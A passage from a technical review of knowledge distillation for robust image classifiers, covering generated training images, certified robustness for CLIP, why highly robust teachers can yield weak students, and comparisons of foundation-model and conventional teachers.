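*PRISM* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on 140,000 diffusion-generated images, about a tenth of the size of ImageNet's training set. The student was slightly worse on most measures than a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet, but better on ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it outperformed a student trained on the real images. A generator that can produce images in many styles may be a better source than photographs for robustness to changes in style, even when photographs are available.

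*When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) takes the opposite approach and uses the teacher to steer a diffusion model towards the images the teacher trained on. The method generated 2,800 images for PACS and 100,000 for ImageNet, and produced better students than earlier data-free methods. Closely matching the training set makes sense if the student will face similar images. It could be counterproductive for natural shift, since the student would again see only a narrow range of styles.

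Hard labels may not suit generated images. A blend of two bird species, for example, has no correct label, but a teacher can still give it a probability vector. In *On Good Practices for Task-Specific Distillation of Large Pretrained Visual Models*, Marrie, Arbel and Mairal (2024) distilled a large DINOv2 model using blended images, which they made by feeding pairs of training images to a version of Stable Diffusion. They also used real images, so their method is not data-free.

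A ResNet-50 student trained from scratch to classify 200 bird species reached 73.3% accuracy without a teacher, 76.0% with distillation on real images, and 79.1% with the blended images added. On a texture dataset, the figures were 63.5%, 66.7% and 69.4%. Adding random ImageNet photographs instead of the blended images raised accuracy on birds from 76.0% to 77.3% but lowered it on textures from 66.7% to 65.8%, so public images help only if they suit the task.

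Hard labels worked less well. When Marrie and colleagues fine-tuned a small DINOv2 model without a teacher and added blends of images from the same class under that class's label, accuracy on birds fell from 87.3% to 83.8%. This suggests that Singh and colleagues' weak results were partly due to generated images that don't quite match their labels, a problem that a good teacher would reduce.

Marrie and colleagues warn that text prompts may fail for medical and microscope images, which are hard to describe in words and may lie outside the domains that CLIP-like models cover. This is a problem for data-free distillation because medical images are among those most likely to be private.

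### Certified robustness for CLIP from text alone

Text-to-image models can also protect a classifier directly. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) protects CLIP ViT-B/32 using only the class names and no real images. Unlike the methods above, this one has a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing. Instead of classifying an image once, the system adds random noise to many copies, classifies each copy and takes a vote:

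$$\hat{f}(x) = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\; P\big(f(x+\delta) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the correct class wins with probability $p > 0.5$, no perturbation of Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.977$, for example, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2 and $R$ is 1.0. Roughly, this works because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many votes.

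CLIP classifies noisy images badly, so Choi and colleagues place a denoiser in front of it. Text-to-image systems such as DeepFloyd-IF generate a small picture and then enlarge it with a second diffusion model. This second model is good at restoring existing images, and the method uses it to clean each noisy copy in one step. The model's second input is normally an enlarged picture, but here it is the noisy image itself. Setting the noise level for that input higher than its true value makes up for much of the mismatch. Multiplying the level by 1.8 raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 25.2% to 29.6% for perturbations of length 0.5.

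The next stage is the first to use generated images. The system generates one image per class, fine-tunes the denoiser on these images, and then fine-tunes CLIP on denoised versions of them. The table shows ImageNet results for perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose classification is correct and guaranteed not to change under these perturbations.

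| Method | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.2 | 1.4 | – |
| Smoothing, no denoiser | 45.2 | 16.8 | 9.8 |
| Smoothing with text-to-image denoiser | 56.2 | 40.0 | 29.6 |
| The same, fine-tuned on generated images | 57.6 | 42.6 | 34.2 |
| Smoothing with a denoiser trained on ImageNet | 54.4 | 38.6 | 30.2 |
| TeCoA, trained on ImageNet | 51.2 | 26.0 | – |

The certified accuracy is higher than what TeCoA achieves against an actual attack, and clean accuracy falls by less than a point. Across eight other datasets, the full method averaged 53.7% under PGD and TeCoA 36.8%. Most of the improvement comes from the denoiser, while fine-tuning on the generated pictures adds 2.6 points under PGD and 4.6 points of certified accuracy. (Choi and colleagues tested on about 500 images per dataset, so differences of two or three points could be noise.)

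The guarantee for lengths up to 0.5 doesn't cover all attacks at 1/255, the smallest radius in common use, because these can reach a length of 1.5. The largest length reported for CLIP's main tests is 1.0, where certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 20.6%.

The method is also much weaker on specialised images. At length 1.0, its certified accuracy was 5.0% on satellite images, 1.4% on skin lesions and 0.8% on crop diseases. TeCoA did no better on these datasets, but the results support the warning about tasks that text-to-image models cover poorly.

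### Why this does not give a small model

The finished system is unsuited to phones because it contains all of CLIP plus a diffusion model, and both must process every noisy copy. A prediction uses 100 copies, while certifying one image uses 10,000 and takes about four minutes on four A100 data-centre GPUs.

A smaller classifier would help a little, but the method would still need the denoiser and the repeated votes. When Choi and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet ResNet-50, accuracy was 57.0% under PGD at length 0.5 and 70.4% on clean images, compared with 51.0% and 55.0% for adversarial training.

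Choi and colleagues did not try distilling the whole system into a small network, but one could try it by using the vote shares as soft labels. The student might become more robust, but it would lose the guarantee unless it also classified many noisy copies of each image and took a vote, because the guarantee holds only for classifiers that do this.

### A combination that seems to be missing

No published study seems to distil an adversarially fine-tuned foundation model into a compact student using only generated images. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues use robust teachers and small students, but the teachers are conventional models trained on small images. Chen and colleagues distil CLIP into a small student using generated images, but neither model is protected against attacks. Choi and colleagues make CLIP robust without real images, but the resulting model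 is larger than the original.

There is no obvious obstacle to the combination. A FARE or TeCoA version of CLIP could label the varied images of Chen and colleagues, while PGD attacked the student on each image. The images would not have to change as the student learned, so they could be generated once and reused for many epochs.

The main doubt is whether robustness learned on generated images would carry over to real ones. It did so only partly on CIFAR-10, but those images came from a generator with random weights, which makes much cruder pictures than a diffusion model. A useful trial would therefore need two controls with the same student and attack: one trained on real images, to measure how much robustness is lost by replacing them, and one trained on generated images without a teacher, to test whether the robust CLIP contributed anything.

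## Why the strongest robust teachers can produce weak students

On CIFAR-10, where researchers have many robust teachers to choose from, a more robust teacher often fails to produce a more robust student. This matters because distilling a robust foundation model makes most sense if the student's robustness increases with the teacher's. Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 with RSLAD, which teaches the student to match its output on an attacked image to the teacher's output on the clean image. Their strongest teacher, with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, produced a student with 44.1%, while a teacher with 56.9% produced a student with 52.2%.

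### Robust saturation

Zi and colleagues noticed this pattern in 2021 and called it robust saturation. They distilled six teachers of increasing size into a ResNet-18. The student's robustness rose with teacher size up to WideResNet-34-10, which is about 4.5 times the student's size, and fell with the two larger teachers. They concluded that a very large teacher is too complex for a small student to imitate.

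However, the teachers differed in more than size. The four smaller ones were trained with TRADES, while the two largest came from another research group, so the decline could be due to the training recipe.

Lee and Chung's 15 teachers help separate the two explanations. All come from RobustBench, which names each model after its paper's first author. The table shows six of them, with RSLAD as the distillation method and accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

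| Teacher | Architecture | Parameters | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.7 | 44.1 |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.4 | 41.1 |
| Carmon | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.9 | 52.2 |
| Sehwag | ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.5 | 45.3 |

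Teacher size can't be the main explanation. The Gowal and Carmon teachers have the same architecture, yet their students are 8.5 points apart. The Sehwag teacher is as small as the student, yet it produces a weaker student than the Rebuffi teacher, which is 24 times larger. The teacher's robustness is also a poor predictor of the student's, with a correlation of only about −0.2 across all 15 teachers.

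Changing the teacher helps more than changing the distillation method. Across six methods, students of the Bartoldson teacher scored between 41.7% and 44.8%, while students of the Chen teacher scored between 50.6% and 53.5%.

Without a teacher, the same ResNet-18 reached 40.9% with ordinary adversarial training on hard labels and 46.5% with TRADES. The strongest teacher's student did slightly better than ordinary adversarial training but worse than TRADES.

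### Confident labels and robust overfitting

Lee and Chung trace the problem to robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that this is common and that stopping training early helps. In one CIFAR-10 example, stopping early reduced the error on attacked test images from 31.1% to 28.4%.

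Lee and Chung attribute the difference between good and bad teachers to confidence, which they measure by the entropy of the teacher's output, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. Entropy is zero when the teacher puts all its probability on one class and about 2.3 when it spreads its probability evenly over CIFAR-10's ten classes. On images attacked to fool the student, the bad teachers usually still put almost all their probability on the correct class. Their soft labels are then nearly hard labels, so they protect the student from overfitting little better than hard labels would.

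To measure the effect on the student, they split the training set in half, train a student on each half and compare the two students' outputs on attacked test images. Let $\hat{y}$ be one student's output, and $\bar{y}$ the normalised geometric mean of the outputs of students trained on different data. The expected loss then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y, \hat{y})\big] = H(y) + \mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\bar{y}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar{y}\,\|\,\hat{y})\big]$$

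With hard labels, $H(y)$ is zero. The middle term is the error the students share, and the last term, the adversarial variance, is how much their predictions differ because they trained on different images. A high variance suggests that each student has fitted peculiarities of its own training images.

The next table gives this variance for four teachers. The drop is how far the student's PGD accuracy falls between its best epoch and its last. The transferable share measures how the teacher responds to attacks on the student.

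| Teacher | Transferable share | Variance | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 98.1% | 0.006 | 0.2 |
| Rebuffi | 67.7% | 0.027 | 0.2 |
| Bartoldson | 19.9% | 0.083 | 5.4 |
| Gowal | 14.9% | 0.306 | 7.0 |

The students' AutoAttack scores seem to have been measured at the end of training, so keeping the checkpoint from the best epoch would probably recover much of the robustness that the Bartoldson and Gowal students lost.

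The best evidence that confidence matters comes from an experiment with a single teacher. Lee and Chung mixed a growing share of the hard label into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs. The students' variance and overfitting rose steadily with that share. The teacher's size and robustness stayed the same, so neither can explain the change.

Their claim about transferable attacks is less convincing. Let $x_S$ be an image attacked to fool the student, and $x_T$ the same image attacked to fool the teacher. The attack on the student counts as transferable if

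$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_S)\,\|\,T(x_T)\big)$$

In other words, the teacher's output on $x_S$ has to be at least as close to its output under direct attack as to its clean output. The teacher can still classify the image correctly. Even on the fifth of attacked training images where they were least certain, the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers classified more than 94% correctly.

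The transferable share has a correlation of about 0.9 with the student's robustness across the 15 teachers, and Lee and Chung call a low share a central cause of the failure. But these results come from RSLAD, in which the teacher never processes attacked images, so its reaction to such images can't directly affect the student. The share is more likely a sign of the teacher's general confidence, which also shapes its outputs on clean images.

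This matters for Fu and colleagues' ordinary CLIP teachers, which were attractive mainly because attacks on the student hardly affected them. By Lee and Chung's measure, such teachers should work poorly. But if the real problem is confidence, a teacher that resists these attacks can still be useful, provided it is unsure about difficult images.

### Reweighting the training images

Lee and Chung's remedy, SAAD, gives less weight to images on which the teacher is confident:

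$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(T(x'_i)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AD}}(x_i, x'_i)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AD}}$ is the loss of IGDM, a 2025 method that extends AdaAD by also comparing how much an attack changes each model's output. SAAD averages the student's weights over the later epochs as well. With the Gowal teacher and a ResNet-18 student, the results under AutoAttack were:

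| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 46.5 |
| RSLAD | 40.6 |
| IGDM | 44.8 |
| IGDM with weight averaging | 48.2 |
| SAAD | 50.4 |

SAAD beats RSLAD by nearly ten points, but only about two of those come from the weighting. The rest come from the IGDM loss and weight averaging. With the Bartoldson teacher, SAAD reached 50.3% and RSLAD 44.4%, both averaged over three runs.

Choosing a better teacher helps more than using SAAD. Plain RSLAD with the Chen teacher reached 52.2%, higher than SAAD with either of the stronger teachers. With a larger version of the Chen teacher, SAAD gained only 0.1 points over IGDM. SAAD is therefore mainly useful when the teacher is fixed.

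Strong teachers don't always produce weak students. On Tiny ImageNet, a teacher with 31.3% accuracy under AutoAttack produced an RSLAD student with 21.4%, about eight points more than the 13.3% from TRADES without a teacher. Lee and Chung nevertheless class this teacher as ineffective. SAAD raised the result to 23.4%. On CIFAR-100, however, RSLAD with a strong teacher was only 0.3 points better than TRADES.

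### Images that a small network cannot learn robustly

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) argue that a confident teacher causes overfitting because a small network cannot learn to classify some training images correctly under attack. They trained 60 models of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds. They took each model at its most robust epoch, attacked the training images with ten-step PGD, and counted the images that all 60 models got wrong.

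There were 8,979 such images (18% of the training set) for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. (The last figure also appears in the paper's table for CIFAR-100, so one of the two is probably a copying error.) Lee and Chung call these images robustly unlearnable, but the label depends on the network, because a larger network can learn many of the images that a small one cannot.

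A small network can still fit these images if it trains for long enough, but apparently only by memorising them. When Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images, a ResNet-18 still reached almost 100% accuracy on those images under attack, and its accuracy on attacked test images rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. But shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images badly damaged test accuracy. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore seem to teach the network almost nothing that helps it on new images.

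### The two-feature model

Lee and Chung then prove, in a simplified setting, that a confident teacher can cause this memorisation. Each image consists of several patches, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One patch contains the signal, which is $\alpha y u$ in a learnable image and $\alpha y v$ in an unlearnable one. The vectors $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. The other patches contain random noise.

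The student is a two-layer network. Its printed formula simplifies to

$$f(X) = \sum_{r}\sum_{p} \langle w_r, x_p\rangle^3, \qquad \langle w_r, v\rangle = 0 \text{ for every } r$$

where $x_p$ is a patch and $w_r$ a weight vector. The condition on the right makes the student blind to $v$. Two teachers are available, both robust and both confident on learnable images. The "bad" teacher can use $v$, so it is also confident on unlearnable images. The "good" teacher can't use $v$ and gives each class a probability of 0.5 on them.

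The student's gradient shows why this matters. Let $m = y f(X')$ be the student's margin on an attacked image, and $q$ the probability that the teacher gives to the correct class on the clean one. With $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, the gradient of the distillation loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - q$$

On an unlearnable image, the student starts with a margin near zero, so $\sigma(m)$ is about 0.5. If $q = 0.5$, the gradient is zero and the student doesn't have to fit the image. If $q = 0.99$, the gradient is −0.49, and training raises the margin to about 4.6. The student can't use $v$ to raise it, so it has to use that image's noise patches.

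The theorem states that, with high probability, the student learns $u$ from either teacher. With the good teacher, its error on new learnable images under attack tends to zero. With the bad teacher, the error is at least about one half, no better than guessing, because an attacker can overpower the signal in a test image by adding the noise the student memorised. The guarantee for the good teacher covers only a limited training time, but that time is longer than the bad teacher's student needs to memorise the noise.

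In this model, hard labels have the same effect as the bad teacher. This fits the experiments, where the Gowal teacher's student was about as robust as one trained on hard labels without a teacher.

### Which assumptions are artificial

The most artificial assumption is that the student cannot represent $v$ at all. Lee and Chung use this to stand for limited capacity, but they assume it rather than derive it from the network's size. The theorem therefore shows what happens if a student cannot represent a feature, not that small networks have this limitation. The evidence for that limitation comes from the image counts.

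The training attack is also unrealistic. It changes only the signal patch, whereas the attacker at test time can change every patch. Lee and Chung present this as an idealised setting in which distillation fails anyway, but it also makes failure easier, because training never attacks the noise that the student memorises. PGD attacks the whole image, and real networks still overfit under it, but the theorem doesn't explain how.

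Other conditions are far from practice:

- The dimension of a patch has to exceed roughly the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10 that would be 2.5 billion, while a whole image has 3,072 values.
- The number of unlearnable images can grow only with the logarithm of the dimension. This would allow about 20 images at that size, far fewer than the 5,217 found for ResNet-18.
- The bad teacher's margin has to exceed the dimension, which makes it almost perfectly certain, and the good teacher has to be completely undecided on unlearnable images.

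Lee and Chung's simulation does not meet the conditions of the theory, although they write that it follows them exactly. It used 200 images, patches of dimension 100 and a teacher margin of 10, while the theorem requires a dimension above 40,000 and a larger margin still. The bad teacher's student still overfitted and the good teacher's did not, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on these conditions.

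The pattern also held on real images. Lee and Chung built training sets from CIFAR-10 in which 0% to 20% of the images were unlearnable. As that share rose, a ResNet-18 overfitted more when trained with the Gowal teacher or without a teacher, but its test robustness stayed stable with the Chen teacher.

### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

The theory suggests a way to choose a teacher before distilling it. One can train a small model adversarially, collect the training images that its most robust checkpoint misclassifies under attack, and measure the average entropy of each candidate teacher's predictions on those attacked images. The teacher with the highest entropy should produce the most robust student. Across 19 public CIFAR-10 models, this entropy had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robustness, while the teacher's clean and robust accuracy were poor predictors of it.

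Lee and Chung also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The low-entropy teacher, a large Gowal model, had 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and an entropy of 0.06. The high-entropy teacher, the larger Chen model, had 57.7% accuracy and an entropy of 1.88. The table gives the ResNet-18 students' accuracy under AutoAttack. The IAD method relies less on the teacher where the teacher seems unreliable.

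| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.1 | 49.6 |
| IAD | 40.5 | 48.7 |
| RSLAD | 38.4 | 49.9 |
| AdaAD | 40.5 | 52.1 |
| IGDM | 43.9 | 52.7 |
| Average | 40.68 | 50.59 |

The less robust teacher produced more robust students with every method, by at least eight points. Its students lost an average of 0.5 points of PGD accuracy after their best epoch, compared with 7.2 for the other teacher's students. Clean accuracy was similar.

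Two teachers can differ in more than entropy. Chen (2021), in *LTD*, trained the high-entropy models on soft labels from another network, which may have given them other properties that help a student. The correlation across 19 teachers makes this less of a concern. But Lee and Chung compare their rule only with the teacher's clean and robust accuracy. Entropy averaged over all training images might predict the student's robustness just as well, and would not require a set of unlearnable images.

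Uncertainty alone is also not enough, because a teacher that gave every class the same probability would have the highest possible entropy, but a student would learn nothing from it. All 19 candidates were already good robust classifiers, so the rule has been useful only for choosing among such models.

Recent methods still tend to use moderately robust teachers. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, from October 2026, uses a WideResNet-34-10 teacher with 54.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its ResNet-18 student reaches 52.5%. The 1.8-point gap shows that the student learned well from this teacher, but it isn't evidence that the student would come as close to a much stronger one.

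### Robust teachers for certified students

Robust teachers can also help a student whose robustness must be provable. Certified training passes the full range of allowed pixel values through the network, layer by layer, and trains on the worst output that the resulting ranges permit. A verifier can then prove for many images that no perturbation within the radius changes the class, but this training lowers clean accuracy.

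*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) added a loss term that pulls the student's internal features towards those of an adversarially trained teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.4% and clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, certified accuracy rose by 1.2 points and clean accuracy by 2.6. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy hardly changed.

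At 2/255, the verifier certified the teacher as robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 64.4% for the student. The student's provable robustness therefore came from certified training, while the teacher contributed better features.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) matched the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. In a common setup, this improved certified accuracy by up to 5.4 points over matching features. In both studies the teacher has the same architecture as the student, so neither involves compression. De Palma hopes that larger teachers will improve results further, but Lee and Chung's results suggest first checking how confident those teachers are.

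### What this predicts for a foundation-model teacher

If Lee and Chung are right, a robust CLIP teacher's usefulness depends on how confident it is about images that the small student can't learn robustly. This may be a problem because web-scale pretraining gives CLIP features that a ResNet-18 may be unable to represent, and a teacher that relies on them could be confident about those images. ResNet-50 students gain less from a robust CLIP teacher than ViT-B/32 students do, which is consistent with this concern but could have other explanations.

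The smaller perturbation radii used with CLIP should make the problem less severe. Lee and Chung repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments at several radii with a ResNet-18 student. The last four columns give the student's robust accuracy, with each teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images in brackets.

| Radius | Unlearnable images | Chen (1.91) | Rebuffi (1.58) | Bartoldson (0.87) | Gowal (0.20) |
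|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 44.4 | 41.9 |

At 8/255, the best and worst teachers' students are almost 14 points apart. At 2/255, the gap is only two points, and almost no images remain unlearnable. But ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10, so many of its images may be unlearnable for a small student even at 2/255.

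Short training should also help. In the two-feature model, the time it takes to memorise noise grows in proportion to the number of training images. The CIFAR-10 students saw 50,000 images 200 times each, whereas MOO-AD's students made ten passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million. A student trained on a constant supply of newly generated images would have even less opportunity to memorise them.

A CLIP teacher's confidence is also easy to change. For example, doubling the temperature reduces a 20-fold difference in probability between two classes to about 4.5-fold. But doubling the temperature softens the labels of learnable images too, and according to the theory, the teacher should stay confident on those. SAAD's per-image weights may therefore be a better remedy.

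Fine-tuning affects confidence too. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that ordinary CLIP can be more certain about attacked CIFAR-10 images than about clean ones, and that fine-tuning designed to correct this makes it more certain about the clean ones. Two equally robust CLIP models could therefore differ a lot as teachers.

No published study seems to have tested the prediction with a foundation-model teacher. Lee and Chung used only conventional teachers, and their largest dataset was Tiny ImageNet. A test would need several robust CLIP models with different entropies, a single small student and the same attack throughout. It would be most informative at perturbation sizes of 4/255 or above, where the choice of teacher made a clear difference on CIFAR-10.

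## Foundation-model teachers compared with conventionally trained ones

To find out whether a foundation model is the better teacher, one has to train the same student with each teacher and change only the teacher. Most of the available comparisons also change something else.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison of the two kinds of teacher needs students with the same architecture and starting weights. MOO-AD's students, for example, start from CLIP, so they already have much of what a randomly initialised ResNet-18 would have to learn. The training images should match too. This is hard to arrange with DAD, which makes its altered images by attacking the teacher, so the images change when the teacher does.

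The choice of loss can change which teacher looks better. Lee and Chung distilled 15 conventional teachers into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using six losses. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for three of the teachers and four of the losses.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's accuracy | ARD | RSLAD | AdaAD | IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 71.6 | 44.9 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 48.8 |
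| Gowal, ResNet-18 | 13 million | 58.5 | 44.1 | 46.6 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.9 | 50.8 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 53.5 |

The Bartoldson teacher produces a slightly better student than the Gowal teacher with ARD and RSLAD, and a slightly worse one with AdaAD and IGDM. The Chen teacher produces the best student with all six losses. A large difference between teachers can therefore hold across losses, but a difference of a point or two may depend on which loss is used.

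Each teacher also needs the same amount of tuning, though the best settings may differ. For *MobileCLIP2*, Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) distilled several CLIP models into one student and tuned the factor that multiplies the teacher's cosine similarities. The best value was 50 for one teacher and 90 for another, so a shared value would have put some teachers at a disadvantage. Maroto and colleagues tuned their robust teachers to maximise the student's robust accuracy but their ordinary teachers to maximise its clean accuracy. This choice may partly explain their finding that ordinary teachers mainly help clean accuracy.

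Comparing adversarial robustness also requires using the same attack and radius for both students, in training and in testing. *RobustBench* (2020) standardised testing by evaluating every model on its leaderboard with AutoAttack. The comparison needs a student trained without a teacher to show whether either teacher helped.

### CLIP and a conventional teacher with the same student

Zhou and colleagues, who developed DAD, came closest to a fair comparison for natural shift. They distilled several teachers into a ResNet-34, including CLIP ViT-L/14 and a ViT-B trained only on ImageNet and made robust with DAT, the method that DAD adapts. The table also includes two of their other runs with the same student.

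| ResNet-34 trained with | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 66.5 | 32.4 |
| DAD, conventional ViT-B teacher | 69.2 | 38.7 |
| DAD, CLIP teacher | 63.6 | 46.0 |
| Plain distillation, CLIP teacher | 74.5 | 41.2 |

When DAD uses CLIP as the teacher instead of a conventionally trained model, the student scores 7.3 points higher on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, but 5.6 points lower on ordinary ImageNet. The two students' averages are nearly equal, at 32.4% and 32.0%, because the conventional teacher's student makes up on other test sets what it loses on ImageNet-R. The better choice of teacher therefore depends on whether the classifier will be used on drawings or ordinary photographs.

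The result depends on the loss. With plain distillation, the CLIP student beats the conventional teacher's DAD student by 5.3 points on ImageNet and 2.5 on ImageNet-R. CLIP's poor result on ordinary ImageNet therefore seems to come from combining CLIP with DAD in a small student, not from CLIP's soft labels themselves.

Most of CLIP's advantage does not transfer to its student. On ImageNet-R, the CLIP teacher leads a ViT-B/16 trained with DAT by 40 points, but its student leads by only about seven. On corrupted images, CLIP does worse than the DAT model.

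This comparison still does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because CLIP ViT-L/14's image encoder has about 3.5 times as many parameters as a ViT-B, and the two DAD students trained on different altered images. A fairer test would use CLIP ViT-B/16 as the foundation-model teacher and train both students on the same images.

### Small students of very large models

Recent model families use much more data and much larger teachers. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a self-supervised vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on images without labels or captions, and a range of smaller models distilled from it. Some of the smaller models are ConvNeXts, which are modern convolutional networks, so they can be compared with ConvNeXts of the same size trained on the labels of ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet.

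Each cell in the next table gives the label-trained model's accuracy, then the distilled model's, for images 256 pixels wide. ImageNet-ReaL is the ordinary ImageNet test set with corrected labels. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Size | Parameters | ImageNet-ReaL | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 29 million | 87.3 → 86.6 | 45.0 → 73.7 | 44.5 → 52.6 |
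| Small | 50 million | 88.9 → 87.9 | 52.8 → 73.7 | 50.8 → 52.6 |
| Base | 89 million | 89.3 → 88.5 | 57.3 → 77.2 | 53.6 → 56.2 |
| Large | 198 million | 89.6 → 88.9 | 58.4 → 81.3 | 55.0 → 59.3 |

The distilled models are slightly less accurate on ordinary images but 20 to 29 points more accurate on ImageNet-R, so the whole gain counts as effective robustness. The gain on ObjectNet is only two to eight points.

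The distilled Tiny and Small models have identical scores on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and again at a resolution of 512 pixels. One of the two rows is probably wrong because of a copying error. The Base and Large models gain 20 and 23 points on ImageNet-R, so the main result doesn't depend on the Tiny and Small results.

Resolution also affects the comparison. At 512 pixels, the label-trained Tiny model's accuracy on ImageNet-R falls from 45.0% to 33.0%, while the distilled model's hardly changes. Testing only at 512 would therefore have shown a gap of 41 points instead of 29.

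The family's vision transformers show how much robustness survives as the student shrinks. These scores are all for 512-pixel images.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-ReaL | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-7B (teacher) | 6,716 million | 90.4 | 91.1 | 79.0 |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 90.3 | 90.0 | 78.6 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
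| ViT-S+ | 29 million | 88.0 | 68.8 | 54.6 |
| ViT-S | 21 million | 87.0 | 60.4 | 50.9 |

ViT-S is 3.4 points less accurate than its teacher on ordinary images and about 30 points less accurate on the two shifted sets. *DINOv3* concludes that distillation can pass on a large model's strength with "little or no loss of quality". This is true of the 840-million-parameter student but not of students small enough to fit on a phone.

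Even so, the smallest student does well for its size. *CanViT* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the distilled DINOv3 ViT-S and measured 81.4% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. That is 3.6 points more than the label-trained ViT-S in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, and on ImageNet-R the DINOv3 student leads by more than 23 points. Part of this lead may come from the larger images, but a ViT-S needs about five times as much arithmetic at 512 pixels as at 256.

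### Separating the teacher from the data

None of these comparisons shows that the teacher caused the gain, because the distilled models also trained on far more images than the conventional ones. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) helps separate the teacher's effect from that of the extra images. Its method, Proteus, distils DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, using only the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. DINOv2's own small models learned from a large teacher on 142 million images. The table compares four ViT-S models, including two from Zhou and colleagues.

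| Teacher | Student's training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | ImageNet | 77.8 | 36.9 | 25.3 | 11.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, plain distillation | ImageNet | 79.3 | 45.9 | 30.6 | 18.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B, Proteus | ImageNet | 81.8 | 51.0 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 142 million images | 81.2 | 53.4 | 40.2 | 34.1 |

The student of a DINOv2 teacher scores 14 points higher on ImageNet-R and 19 points higher on ImageNet-A than the model trained on the same images with labels. Using more than 100 times as many images adds only another 2.4 and 3.0 points, respectively. These figures are approximate because the training recipes differ, but the student apparently doesn't need to be trained on the huge dataset if its teacher was.

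The two DINOv2 students in the table had different teachers, but the two ViT-L students both learned from DINOv2's largest model. The one trained on 142 million images scored 74.6% on ImageNet-R and 71.4% on ImageNet-A. The one trained on ImageNet alone scored 73.9% and 68.7%, but it made fewer errors on corrupted images.

A teacher's training data is a likely source of the robustness it passes on. *DINOv2* (2023) lists DINO, an earlier self-supervised ViT-B trained only on ImageNet, at 37.0% on ImageNet-R. This is almost the same as the label-trained ViT-S and far below the 63.3% of DINOv2's ViT-B. iBOT, a self-supervised ViT-L trained on ImageNet-22k, reaches 51.0%. Training methods also improved between these models, so data may not account for the whole difference. But DINO's low score suggests that learning without labels isn't enough to make a model robust to natural shift.

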